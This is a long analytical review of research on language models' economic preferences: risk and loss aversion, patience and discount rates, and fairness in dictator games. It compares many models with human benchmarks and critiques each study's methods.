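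The overall level is hard to interpret because the benchmark measures such different things. Part of it is self-report questionnaires written for people, such as one on how much the respondent enjoys thinking, and a model's answers to these are weak evidence of how it chooses. The game theory tests reward behaviour close to the theoretical equilibrium, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma means betraying the other player, while the tests of group behaviour reward efficient cooperation. A model that cooperated in every game would therefore lose points in one part of the benchmark and gain them in another. If Bini and colleagues are right that larger models are more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences, a single trend across model sizes also hides the difference that matters most for delegated choices.

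All of the models in Bini and colleagues' study and in Buchanan and Foster's answered without extended deliberation. Newer models often have a reasoning mode, in which they write a long intermediate text before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without this mode on four rules: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. This independence rule is different from the one about useless third options. Under it, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. A chooser who follows all four rules acts as if maximising expected utility.

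Models with reasoning switched on followed the rules of rational choice more often, across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues call the use of models without reasoning in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". That looks too strong given Buchanan and Foster's results, where models without reasoning always respected dominance and rarely gave circular rankings of portfolios. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A portfolio menu gives two numbers for each option, while some of the tests by Tak and colleagues leave the goal open to interpretation. Models without reasoning may be consistent when they only have to compare numbers, but inconsistent when they first have to decide what matters.

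Reasoning also moves choices towards the highest expected value. Tak and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, the small model Qwen3 4B switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average, and showed little of the human aversion to losses. By contrast, Bini and colleagues found that large models without reasoning often gave human-like answers about preferences. No one has run the same questions on the same large models with reasoning on and off, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from reasoning rather than from the models and questions.

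Some departures from the theory persisted. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins, as if fewer than half the balls in the second were red. They also prefer the first urn when black wins, as if fewer than half were black, and both can't be true. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the common human answer to Ellsberg's question every time. Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on, also strongly preferred known odds when the expected values were equal. Ambiguity aversion's recurrence across model generations suggests that it is one of the more durable deviations, though Tak and colleagues used a single choice between known and unknown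 odds, and a chooser with no preference could pick either.

Another remaining departure from rational choice is worse for a model that trades. People usually ask more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. Qwen3 4B did the reverse, and Tak and colleagues saw similar results in other reasoning models and with other wordings of the question. An agent that would buy a mug for $6 and sell it for $5 loses a dollar each time a trader sells it the mug and buys it back. Circular preferences allow the same kind of exploitation. Tak and colleagues did not test whether a trader could do this, since they only asked for the buying and selling prices separately, and a model that remembered its last purchase might refuse. They suggest that training for helpfulness makes models quote fair prices that don't favour themselves, which would be a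 weakness in a negotiator, though a virtue in an assistant.

Reasoning did not make Qwen3 4B's preferences harder to change. When the prompt assigned it a fearful state of mind, it refused nearly every gamble in the tested range, including ones far better than the sure sum, but its compliance with the four rules fell only modestly. It reasoned that a frightened person would avoid the gamble and chose accordingly. A model like this may pass a consistency test under each prompt and still give two clients different advice because one sounded worried.

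## How much risk do language models take?

Consistency tests don't show how much risk a model will take with someone's money, because a model can choose consistently and still be timid or reckless. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the widest survey of this question, gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude and asked each question 100 times. The models range from tiny open-weight ones such as SmolLM 360M to GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The open-weight models are the versions available in January 2025, so the survey covers an older generation.

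### Five tests on fifty models

Two of the tests rely on the model's description of itself. In one, it labels itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and in the other, it rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

The remaining tests offer gambles. In the betting task, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. In the coin-toss task, it picks one of six options, which range from a guaranteed $28, through a toss that pays $12 or $60, to a toss that pays $2 or $70. In the fund task, it divides $100 between a share-index fund and a Treasury bond. The fund returns 9.08% a year on average with a standard deviation of 17.93%, and the bond returns 4.25% with a standard deviation of 1.98%.

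Ouyang and colleagues then multiplied the amounts in the three gambles by 10 and by 100. At each level they ranked the models from most cautious to most risk-taking and calculated R-squared, the share of the variation in the new ranks that the original ranks explain.

| Task | Lowest average | Highest average | R-squared at 10 times the stakes | R-squared at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, 0 to 10 | 0.00 (Baichuan2 7B) | 8.11 (Zephyr 7B) | not tested | not tested |
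| Stake out of $10 | 0.00 (Gemma 2 2B and 9B) | 9.56 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Coin tosses, 1 (safest) to 6 | 1.00 (ChatGLM 6B) | 6.00 (Gemma 7B and two others) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Index fund, 0 to 10 | 1.93 (a modified Llama 3 8B) | 9.00 (SEA-LION 7B) | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The models' answers span nearly the whole of each scale. On the label question, 23 of the 50 models picked "risk-averse" in more than half of their valid answers, 18 picked "risk-neutral", 5 picked "risk-loving", and 4 had no majority. Models from the same family can also differ widely. The standard Llama 3 8B put 6.8 out of 10 into the index fund, while the modified version put in 1.9.

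Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". The fund task supports this, since an R-squared of 0.95 means the order of the models barely changed. The other two tasks support it less. An R-squared of 0.45 is a correlation of 0.67, so a model could still move many places. In two of the three tasks, the order also held better at 100 times the stakes than at 10 times, so some of the reshuffling is probably chance rather than a response to larger sums.

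The idea of a persona fits the evidence less well when the task changes. Across the 50 models, the correlation between the average stake in the bet and the average share in the index fund is only about 0.3. RakutenAI 7B always staked $1 of its $10 in the bet but always put 8 out of 10 into the fund. Zephyr 7B gave itself the highest willingness to take risks but chose the "risk-averse" label in 99% of its answers. When Ouyang and colleagues pooled all the models, self-descriptions did predict choices in the expected direction, but in each of the three gambles only one of the two labels, risk-loving or risk-averse, had a clear effect.

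### What the gambles pick up besides caution

Each dollar staked gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67, or about 15 cents, on average, so a chooser who cares only about the average gain stakes all $10. No model staked that much on average, but this doesn't show that all fifty are risk averse. A model that picked a number at random would stake about $5 on average, which would look like moderate caution. Some small models may not have understood the task. Yi 6B's answers have a standard deviation of $6.46, which is impossible if they all lie between $0 and $10, so it must sometimes have staked more than it had.

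The wording of the bet causes a different problem for models that can do the arithmetic, because it doesn't make clear whether a winner also gets the stake back. If the two and a half times includes the stake, each dollar loses about 17 cents on average, and the best stake is $0. On average, o1-preview staked $4.10, which looks cautious. But the standard deviation was $4.85, close to the largest possible for that average, so nearly every stake must have been close to $0 or $10. The model may have read the bet one way in some runs and the other way in the rest.

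The coin-toss task lists its options from safest to riskiest, and Ouyang and colleagues describe shuffling the order only for the label question. Gemma 7B chose the last and riskiest option all 100 times. But it staked only $3.16 in the bet and picked the "risk-averse" label in 89% of its valid answers, so it may have chosen that coin toss because it came last in the list.

### Twelve models on one scale

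Buchanan and Foster avoid much of this trouble by estimating risk aversion from hundreds of portfolio menus and removing the effect of position. Their twelve estimates of β, for models publicly available in June 2026, are all positive. They range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, which is nearly four times as high.

One choice shows what this range does. Suppose the safe portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Their formula subtracts β times the variance plus the squared return:

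V(safe) = 5 − β(100 + 25) = 5 − 125β

V(risky) = 10 − β(900 + 100) = 10 − 1,000β

The two portfolios have equal value when 875β = 5, or β = 0.0057. GPT-4o has a β of 0.007, which gives the safe portfolio a value of 4.1 and the risky one 3.0, so it leans towards the safe one. GPT-4o mini has a β of 0.004, which gives values of 4.5 and 6.0, so it leans towards the risky one. A client would therefore get opposite recommendations from OpenAI's larger and smaller models.

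The strength of each model's lean also depends on κ, which converts value into logit points. The table applies both estimates to this menu at a temperature of 1. The figures for the closed models could be several points off because Buchanan and Foster report β to only three decimal places.

| Model | β | Share of answers choosing the risky portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 38% |
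| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 39% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 83% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 79% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 67% |

Four models lean towards the safe portfolio and eight towards the risky one. Llama 3.1 8B, the second most risk-averse model, chooses almost at random because its κ is tiny. The split also depends on how the question is worded, since Ministral's β falls past the switching point with either of the alternative wordings.

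For the open models, the formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps on the menus selected for estimation, but only 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random from the same grid. The estimates of β are nearly the same on both sets, so the ranking holds, but the predicted shares for any single menu are rough.

These values of β are easier to judge on economists' scale of relative risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk. If the portfolio is the client's whole wealth and returns are modest, relative risk aversion is about 200 × β. The twelve models then range from 0.6 to 2.3, with GPT-4o mini at 0.8 and GPT-4o at 1.4. An investor with a constant value of 1 would be just willing to accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves her wealth.

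### Why the two studies disagree

Ouyang and colleagues report that some models are risk-neutral or even risk-loving, while every model in the portfolio experiment is risk-averse. The choice of models explains part of the difference. The three that always took the riskiest coin toss were Gemma 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and SEA-LION 7B, all fairly small open models, and none of them is among the twelve in the portfolio experiment.

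The tasks also explain part of the variation in results. Labels and self-ratings do not measure how a model chooses between returns, and a single menu in a fixed order cannot distinguish a preference for risk from a tendency to pick the last option. When a study uses hundreds of menus and swaps the positions of the options, favouring one position would not produce a β below zero.

The age of the models may matter too, but nobody has run the survey's five tests on models from 2026. Three models, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, appear in both studies. They rank in the same order of risk aversion in the portfolio experiment as in the bet, where they staked $0, $3.39 and $4.74. In the fund task they are almost tied, at 7.0, 6.7 and 6.9 out of 10.

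If the fund and the bond move independently, the portfolio formula implies that Gemma 2 9B should put about 83% of the money into the index fund, GPT-4o about 94% and GPT-4o mini all of it. But all three put in roughly 70%. Perhaps they repeat the conventional advice to keep somewhat more than half of one's savings in shares, regardless of how they choose between unfamiliar portfolios. People saving for retirement are more likely to ask something like the fund question, so for them the tilts of these three models may be more alike than the models' values of β suggest.

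### Losses and framing

The caution in these gambles may come from a dislike of losing rather than a dislike of uncertainty. Economists measure dislike of losing with the loss aversion coefficient, λ, which is the weight a person gives a loss relative to a gain of the same size. The usual human benchmark is 2.25, so someone who would lose $100 on tails wants to win at least $225 on heads. Yee and Sharma's *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* used invented financial scenarios to estimate λ for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimates ranged from 1.12 to 1.90, so the minimum win these models would want on the same bet is between $112 and $190.

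In the $10 bet, if the winner keeps the stake, a chooser should stake everything when their loss aversion, λ, is below 0.825/0.67, or about 1.23, and nothing when it is above. The four models' estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, so a small difference in loss aversion could produce a large difference in stakes.

Yee and Sharma conclude that models are less biased than people on most measures, which seems right for loss aversion. Their evidence on the disposition effect, the habit of selling winning shares too early and holding on to losers, is harder to interpret. They report ratios of 0.01 to 0.21 for models and 1.6 for people. Researchers usually calculate this ratio by dividing the rate at which investors sell winners by the rate at which they sell losers, so 1 means no bias. If Yee and Sharma used that definition, the models have a strong bias in the opposite direction, because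 even the highest of their ratios means selling losers almost five times as readily as winners. Assigning the models a loss-averse character in the prompt raised λ to 3.0, above the human benchmark, so the value measured without such a prompt is only a default.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of 360 people in the United States. They built three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the money was a gain or a loss, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They posed each version ten times and correlated the resulting choice rates with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff.

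The frontier models fell into two groups. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. No frontier model resembled people much. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices. Among open models, the version of Qwen2.5 7B trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models, and the ordinary version like the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues found the same split in other pairs and conclude that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference. Tak and colleagues saw a similar move towards the average payoff when they switched on reasoning in a single small model.

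The reasoning models were also almost unaffected by the order of the options, which strongly influenced the conversational models. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, every frontier model moved away from the highest average payoff, the reasoning models a little and the conversational models a lot. This result matters to companies because a sales record is much more like a list of past payoffs than a set of stated odds.

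Conversational models also chose differently for gains than for losses, and Ge and colleagues were surprised to find people less sensitive to this difference than the models. Their measure may explain the result. Suppose the choice is first between a sure $60 and a 70% chance of $100, and then between a sure loss of $60 and a 70% chance of losing $100. Someone who follows the averages takes the gamble in the first case and the sure loss in the second, so the measure gives the highest score to a chooser whose preference reverses. People who take the sure gain and then gamble to avoid the sure loss also reverse, so the measure counts this classic human pattern as consistent. Someone who dislikes risk in both cases takes the sure option each time and gets the lowest score.

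The split between the groups rests on only three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out the ways people depart from choosing by average payoff. If it holds more widely, it limits what we can learn from Buchanan and Foster's estimates of β, which come only from models that answer without deliberating. A reasoning model that chooses by average payoff would have a β near zero and take the riskier portfolio on most menus, but nobody has yet estimated β for such a model.

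### What caution would mean for a firm

A more cautious firm demands a higher expected return before it approves a project. We can calculate this minimum return from β by treating a project as a portfolio, although this applies the estimates outside the task that produced them. Suppose a firm can earn 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or launch a project with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen 3 8B would require an expected return of about 7.5% to approve the project, GPT-4o mini 8.4%, GPT-4o 11.3% and Ministral 3 8B 17%. If the project were expected to return 12%, only Ministral 3 8B would reject it.

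Whether the higher hurdle is a mistake depends on who bears the risk. A shareholder who owns pieces of a hundred companies loses little when one project fails, so she wants each company to take risks that average out across her holdings. The owner of a family business has most of her wealth in one place and may be right to demand 17%. If a prompt asks whether to go ahead without mentioning the owners, the answer depends on the model's default.

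Entering a new market involves difficulties that the gambles leave out. Nobody knows the odds, the firm can't recover most of what it spends, and waiting a year may reveal whether customers want the product. A model's dislike of unknown odds could matter more here than its β. Borrowing increases the return on the owners' money in good years but can bankrupt the firm in bad ones, while the worst outcome in the betting task is losing an imaginary $10.

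A small stake is a poor test of this kind of caution. Consider a person with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2, close to the top of the models' range. If she gets her stake back when she wins, staking the full $10 gains her $1.55 on average, and the uncertainty costs her about a quarter of a cent, so she should stake all $10. A model that stakes $4 must be responding to something else, such as the thought of losing, the wording or a habit of picking numbers near the middle. Raising the stake to $1,000 doesn't solve this, because the prompt never mentions how much money the model has besides the stake.

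Ouyang and colleagues tested something closer to a firm's decisions. They had Mistral 7B read the transcripts of 9,348 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies from 2015 to 2019 and forecast how each company would change its capital spending over the next year. A score of 1 means a substantial increase and −1 a substantial decrease. The unmodified model averaged 0.124, a mild increase. Versions with extra alignment training scored closer to zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that such models could cause severe underinvestment. But the score is 0 both when a model forecasts no change and when it answers that the text contains no information, so a low average may mean only that the model found less in the transcript. The model was also asked what the managers plan to do, and it could predict low spending while recommending more.

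## How patient are language models?

A firm that enters a new market spends money this year and earns it back over many years, so its decision depends on patience as well as caution. Economists measure patience by offering a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, such as $50 today or $80 in 100 days. Psychologists often describe the answers with a hyperbolic formula:

value today = amount / (1 + k × days)

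Here k measures how quickly a delayed sum loses value. If k is 0.0016, the $80 is worth about $69 today (80/1.16), so the chooser waits. If k is 0.013, the same $80 is worth about $35 today (80/2.3), so the chooser takes the $50. Someone who finds the two options equally attractive has a k of 0.006.

The formula differs from compound interest, under which a delayed sum loses the same percentage every year. With a k of 0.013, a sum loses 57% of its value over the first 100 days and 36% of what is left over the next 100. People often discount the future this way, while firms normally plan with a compound rate. Researchers have not settled which formula describes language models better.

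### From impatient to patient

Early results made models look very impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told two OpenAI models to act as survey participants earning tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years later. The extra tokens amounted to annual interest rates of 5% to 200%. Goli and Singh asked the questions in 22 languages.

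GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest rate rose. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but took the later reward only 16% of the time, and its estimated discount rate was above 100% a year in every language. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it took the later reward 34.5% of the time, though its discount rate stayed above 100% in many languages. Goli and Singh also ran the English version in dollars and estimated a discount rate of 119%. Earlier studies of people choosing between dollar amounts found rates of 4% to 30%.

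*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports the opposite result from a different test, a 27-question survey that psychologists use to estimate k. Qwen3 4B had a k of 0.0025, and Qwen3 8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the human control group in the original study.

The two studies compare models with very different groups of people, as we can see by converting each estimate into the amount in a year that would be worth as much as $100 today. The figures based on k are extrapolations, because the survey's longest delay is about six months.

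| Chooser | Sum in a year worth $100 today |
|---|---|
| Human control group, k = 0.013 | $575 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, at 119% a year | $219 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 8B, k = 0.0016 | $158 |
| People in the earlier dollar studies, at 4% to 30% | $104 to $130 |

GPT-4 was therefore already more patient in 2023 than the control group that makes the newer models look patient. Claude and Gemini would look impatient next to the people in the dollar studies. Models have probably become more patient, but whether they went from less patient than people to more patient depends partly on which people the researchers compared them with.

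### The interest rates behind sixteen models' choices

The patience test by Fish and colleagues expresses each model's choices as an annual interest rate instead of comparing them with human choices. Besides the one-year delay, it covers delays of one month (with later sums of up to $105), six months (up to $115) and five years (up to $250). The table shows the rate that best fits each model's choices and the reliability score for all four delays combined.

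| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
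| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
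| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 |

Fourteen of the sixteen models have an overall rate between 3.8% and 7.5%. This is close to what savers could earn on safe bonds in 2024 and 2025, so the models may be doing financial arithmetic. A user who can invest $100 at 5% should refuse to trade it for less than $105 in a year, however patient she is. The rates may therefore reflect what the models assume about interest rates as much as how they value the future.

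Newer models were not always more patient. The overall rate fell from 11.4% to 5.3% across Anthropic's releases, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in November 2025, was far less patient than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of 20 trials, the newer model took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the payer might default and that keeping track of the payment was not worth $5. In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-4's explanations also mentioned risk more often as the delay grew. This adds to the suspicion that distrust of the payer can look like impatience.

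Nine of the sixteen models had their highest rate at the one-month delay. Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost of waiting could explain this. If the trouble of waiting is worth $1 on a sum of $100, it equals interest of about 12% a year over one month but only 0.2% a year over five years. Hyperbolic discounting would also produce rates that fall as the delay grows. But neither explains why twelve models had a higher rate at five years than at one year, although some of these differences are small.

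Fish and colleagues added 36 user names to the question, which had little effect on the rates. The names came from a study of hiring discrimination and included equal numbers typical of Black and white men and women. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a significant bias, which was by the user's gender and in the same direction as the difference between men and women in a worldwide survey.

### Patience that depends on the question

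Rios-Sialer and colleagues found Qwen3 much less patient when they changed the method, varying the later sum in each of the 27 survey questions until the model switched its answer. The median discount rate k rose from 0.0025 to 0.018 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.0016 to 0.057 for Qwen3 8B. Both models went from more patient than the human control group to less patient. The medians leave out questions where the search found no switch, one for the 4B model and 19 for the 8B model.

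Asking Qwen3 4B to reason first made its answers worse. It preferred $31 today to $85 in a week, citing possible inflation, and still took the $31 when the later sum reached $620. When prompted to play a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched to the later payment at $925, even though its reasoning was nearly identical and still favoured taking the money now. An answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning is weak evidence of how patient the model is.

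The order of the options affected larger models' choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or a payoff of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. At any interest rate below about 18%, even the smallest ten-year payoff is worth more. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payoff every time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94% and 17% of the time, respectively. At the 5.5% rate that Fish and colleagues found for Haiku, it should always wait, so that rate does not predict its choices here. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models in these experiments, chose the ten-year payoff most of the time in either order.

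Other prompts gave a deadline. If the user needs the money within two years, only the six-month option pays out in time. Qwen3 4B still chose the ten-year payoff 82% of the time, while GPT-5.4 chose it 1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. This choice is a mistake rather than a sign of patience, because the money would arrive eight years too late.

### Job offers and instructions to be patient

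A job search is closer to a real decision, because the chooser has to act several times without knowing what comes next. In a model by the economist John McCall, a worker receives wage offers one at a time and either accepts one or waits for the next. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. Suppose weekly offers are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000, the job lasts forever and the worker earns nothing while waiting. She should accept any offer above about $724 if she values a dollar next week at 95 cents today, or above about $627 if she values it at 90 cents. A researcher can therefore infer her patience from the lowest offer she will accept.

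Cook and colleagues used this method on open-weight models. They found that fixed values explained the models' answers less well than in the games of dividing money, and that the inferred preferences were more fragile. They also report that discounting was stable when they controlled the prompt tightly, which users rarely do. An accepted offer is also harder to interpret than a choice between two sums of money, since even a perfectly patient model may accept a low wage if it expects worse offers.

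Tak and colleagues suggest another reason to doubt that models are as patient as they appear. They found that models with reasoning switched on had only "a limited representation of monetary depreciation", meaning that they took little account of money losing value over time. A model that leaves out discounting will look very patient even though it hasn't weighed the future against the present.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users can reliably adjust a model's patience by telling 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model then read eight numbered choices between a few cents soon and 20 cents later, and gave the number of the first choice at which it would wait. That answer was used to calculate the model's discount factor, the present value of a dollar paid later,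 which could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to the maximum possible shift between the two instructions. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. None of the 12 models responded to whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe.

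The test is a poor measure of how patient these models are. If the delay is four weeks, even a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 95% a year, so the scale can't distinguish a model with a rate of 5% from one with a rate of 90%. The answer format is also difficult for models without a reasoning mode, which must compare eight pairs of amounts and reply with a single number. The same version of GPT-4o gave scattered answers here but fairly consistent ones when Fish and colleagues asked about one pair at a time and asked for its reasons.

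### What a discount rate does to a plan

Suppose a firm can spend $100 now to receive $150 in five years. To decide, it divides the $150 by (1 + r)⁵, where r is its annual discount rate, and subtracts the cost:

- At 5%, 150/1.276 = 117.5, a gain of $17.50.
- At 12%, 150/1.762 = 85.1, a loss of $14.90.

The firm should accept the project if its discount rate is below about 8.4%. At the five-year rates from the test by Fish and colleagues, eleven of the sixteen models would accept it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would reject it, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus are too close to the threshold to classify. Differences in discount rates matter more for longer plans. A promised $100 in five years is worth $78 today at 5% and $57 at 12%, while the same amount in twenty years is worth $38 at 5% and $10 at 12%.

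A discount rate is different from a lean towards long-term strategy, because a manager can prefer the long-term plan on principle without calculating what its returns are worth today. A low discount rate can also hurt the firm. If the firm borrows $100 at 9% for a project that returns $150 after five years, it will owe about $154 by then. A model that uses a 5% discount rate would still recommend the project unless the prompt mentioned the cost of borrowing.

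Telling a model which interest rate to use seems to work much better than asking it in general terms to be patient. In the competency test by Fish and colleagues, which states the rate, 15 of the models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. Those were single choices with one payment each, and a business plan with uncertain returns over many years leaves more room for error.

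## How do language models divide money and work?

When a manager sets bonuses or a negotiator makes an offer, one person's gain is another's loss, so the choice depends partly on how much the chooser minds an unequal result. Economists study this with two simple games about dividing a pot of money.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A purely selfish responder would accept a single cent, so a purely selfish proposer who expects this would offer only that. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, summarise earlier experiments in which people offered slightly more than 40% on average and most often exactly half. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse, so a purely selfish proposer gives nothing, and fear of refusal can't explain any money a proposer does give.

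### Offers in the dictator game

Cook and colleagues used a version of the dictator game in which the second player may refuse the offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot. They tested ten open-weight models with three prompts. In the first-person prompt, the model chooses how much of a pot to offer the user. The other two prompts describe a game between Player A and Player B. One tells the model that it is Player A, and the other asks it to help Player A. The table gives the average offers implied by their regressions when the prompt didn't ask for reasons.

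| Model | Dividing with the user | Playing as Player A | Advising Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
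| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 34% |

As Player A, eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54%. The other two, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, offered almost nothing, though Maverick offered 20% when the other player was the user.

As a check, Cook and colleagues also ran a game in which the second player chooses which of the two shares to take. A selfish first player should then divide the pot evenly, and all eight models came close to that. When giving advice, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended 60% in one game and 1% in the other. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended about half in both, so we can't tell from their answers whether they noticed the difference between the games.

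### Why a weight above one half leads to an even split

Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which Cook and colleagues fitted to the offers, gives an offer of a share p of a pot of size 1 the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α is the weight on being ahead, where the player's lead is 1 − 2p, and β is the weight on being behind.

Suppose the player is ahead and offers one more cent. She loses the cent, but her lead shrinks by two cents, which is worth 2α cents to her. She gains from giving the cent only if 2α is greater than 1, so α must be above 0.5. If it is, she gains from every cent she gives until the shares are equal. Past that point, each cent costs her a cent and puts her further behind, so she stops at half. If α is below 0.5, she gives nothing.

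Cook and colleagues put the average human α at about 0.42 and estimate about 1.8 for Mistral v0.3. (They report both as logarithms, −0.86 and 0.596.) The formula then gives these values:

| Offer | Value at α = 0.42 | Value at α = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | −0.80 |
| 30% | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A chooser with the average human weight keeps everything, while Mistral v0.3 splits evenly. Many people do share in these games, because people's weights vary and some are above 0.5. Llama 4 Maverick's estimate is 0.17, and the others range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it gave the same answer every time.

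Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people typically are. The direction seems right, but the sizes of the estimates are less certain. Any α above 0.5 makes an even split best, so the difference between 1.5 and 3.7 reflects only how rarely a model's answers fall below half. The formula also never makes 30% the best offer, so using it means treating Phi 4 Reasoning's average recommendation of 30% as random variation around some other answer.

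The human benchmark of 0.42 may also be the wrong number. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) follows the usual notation, in which α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. It gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Cook and colleagues swap the letters, so if they copied the human estimates letter by letter, 0.42 is the human weight on being behind. Either way, the human weight on being ahead would be below 0.5, and most of the models' estimates are well above it.

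### Playing the game and advising the player

The last column of the table matters most to anyone who asks a model for advice. Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout all go from about half of the pot when playing to almost nothing when advising. The formula can't describe both answers with one α. For Mistral Small 3.1, the estimated α is 1.5, but its advice requires an α below 0.5.

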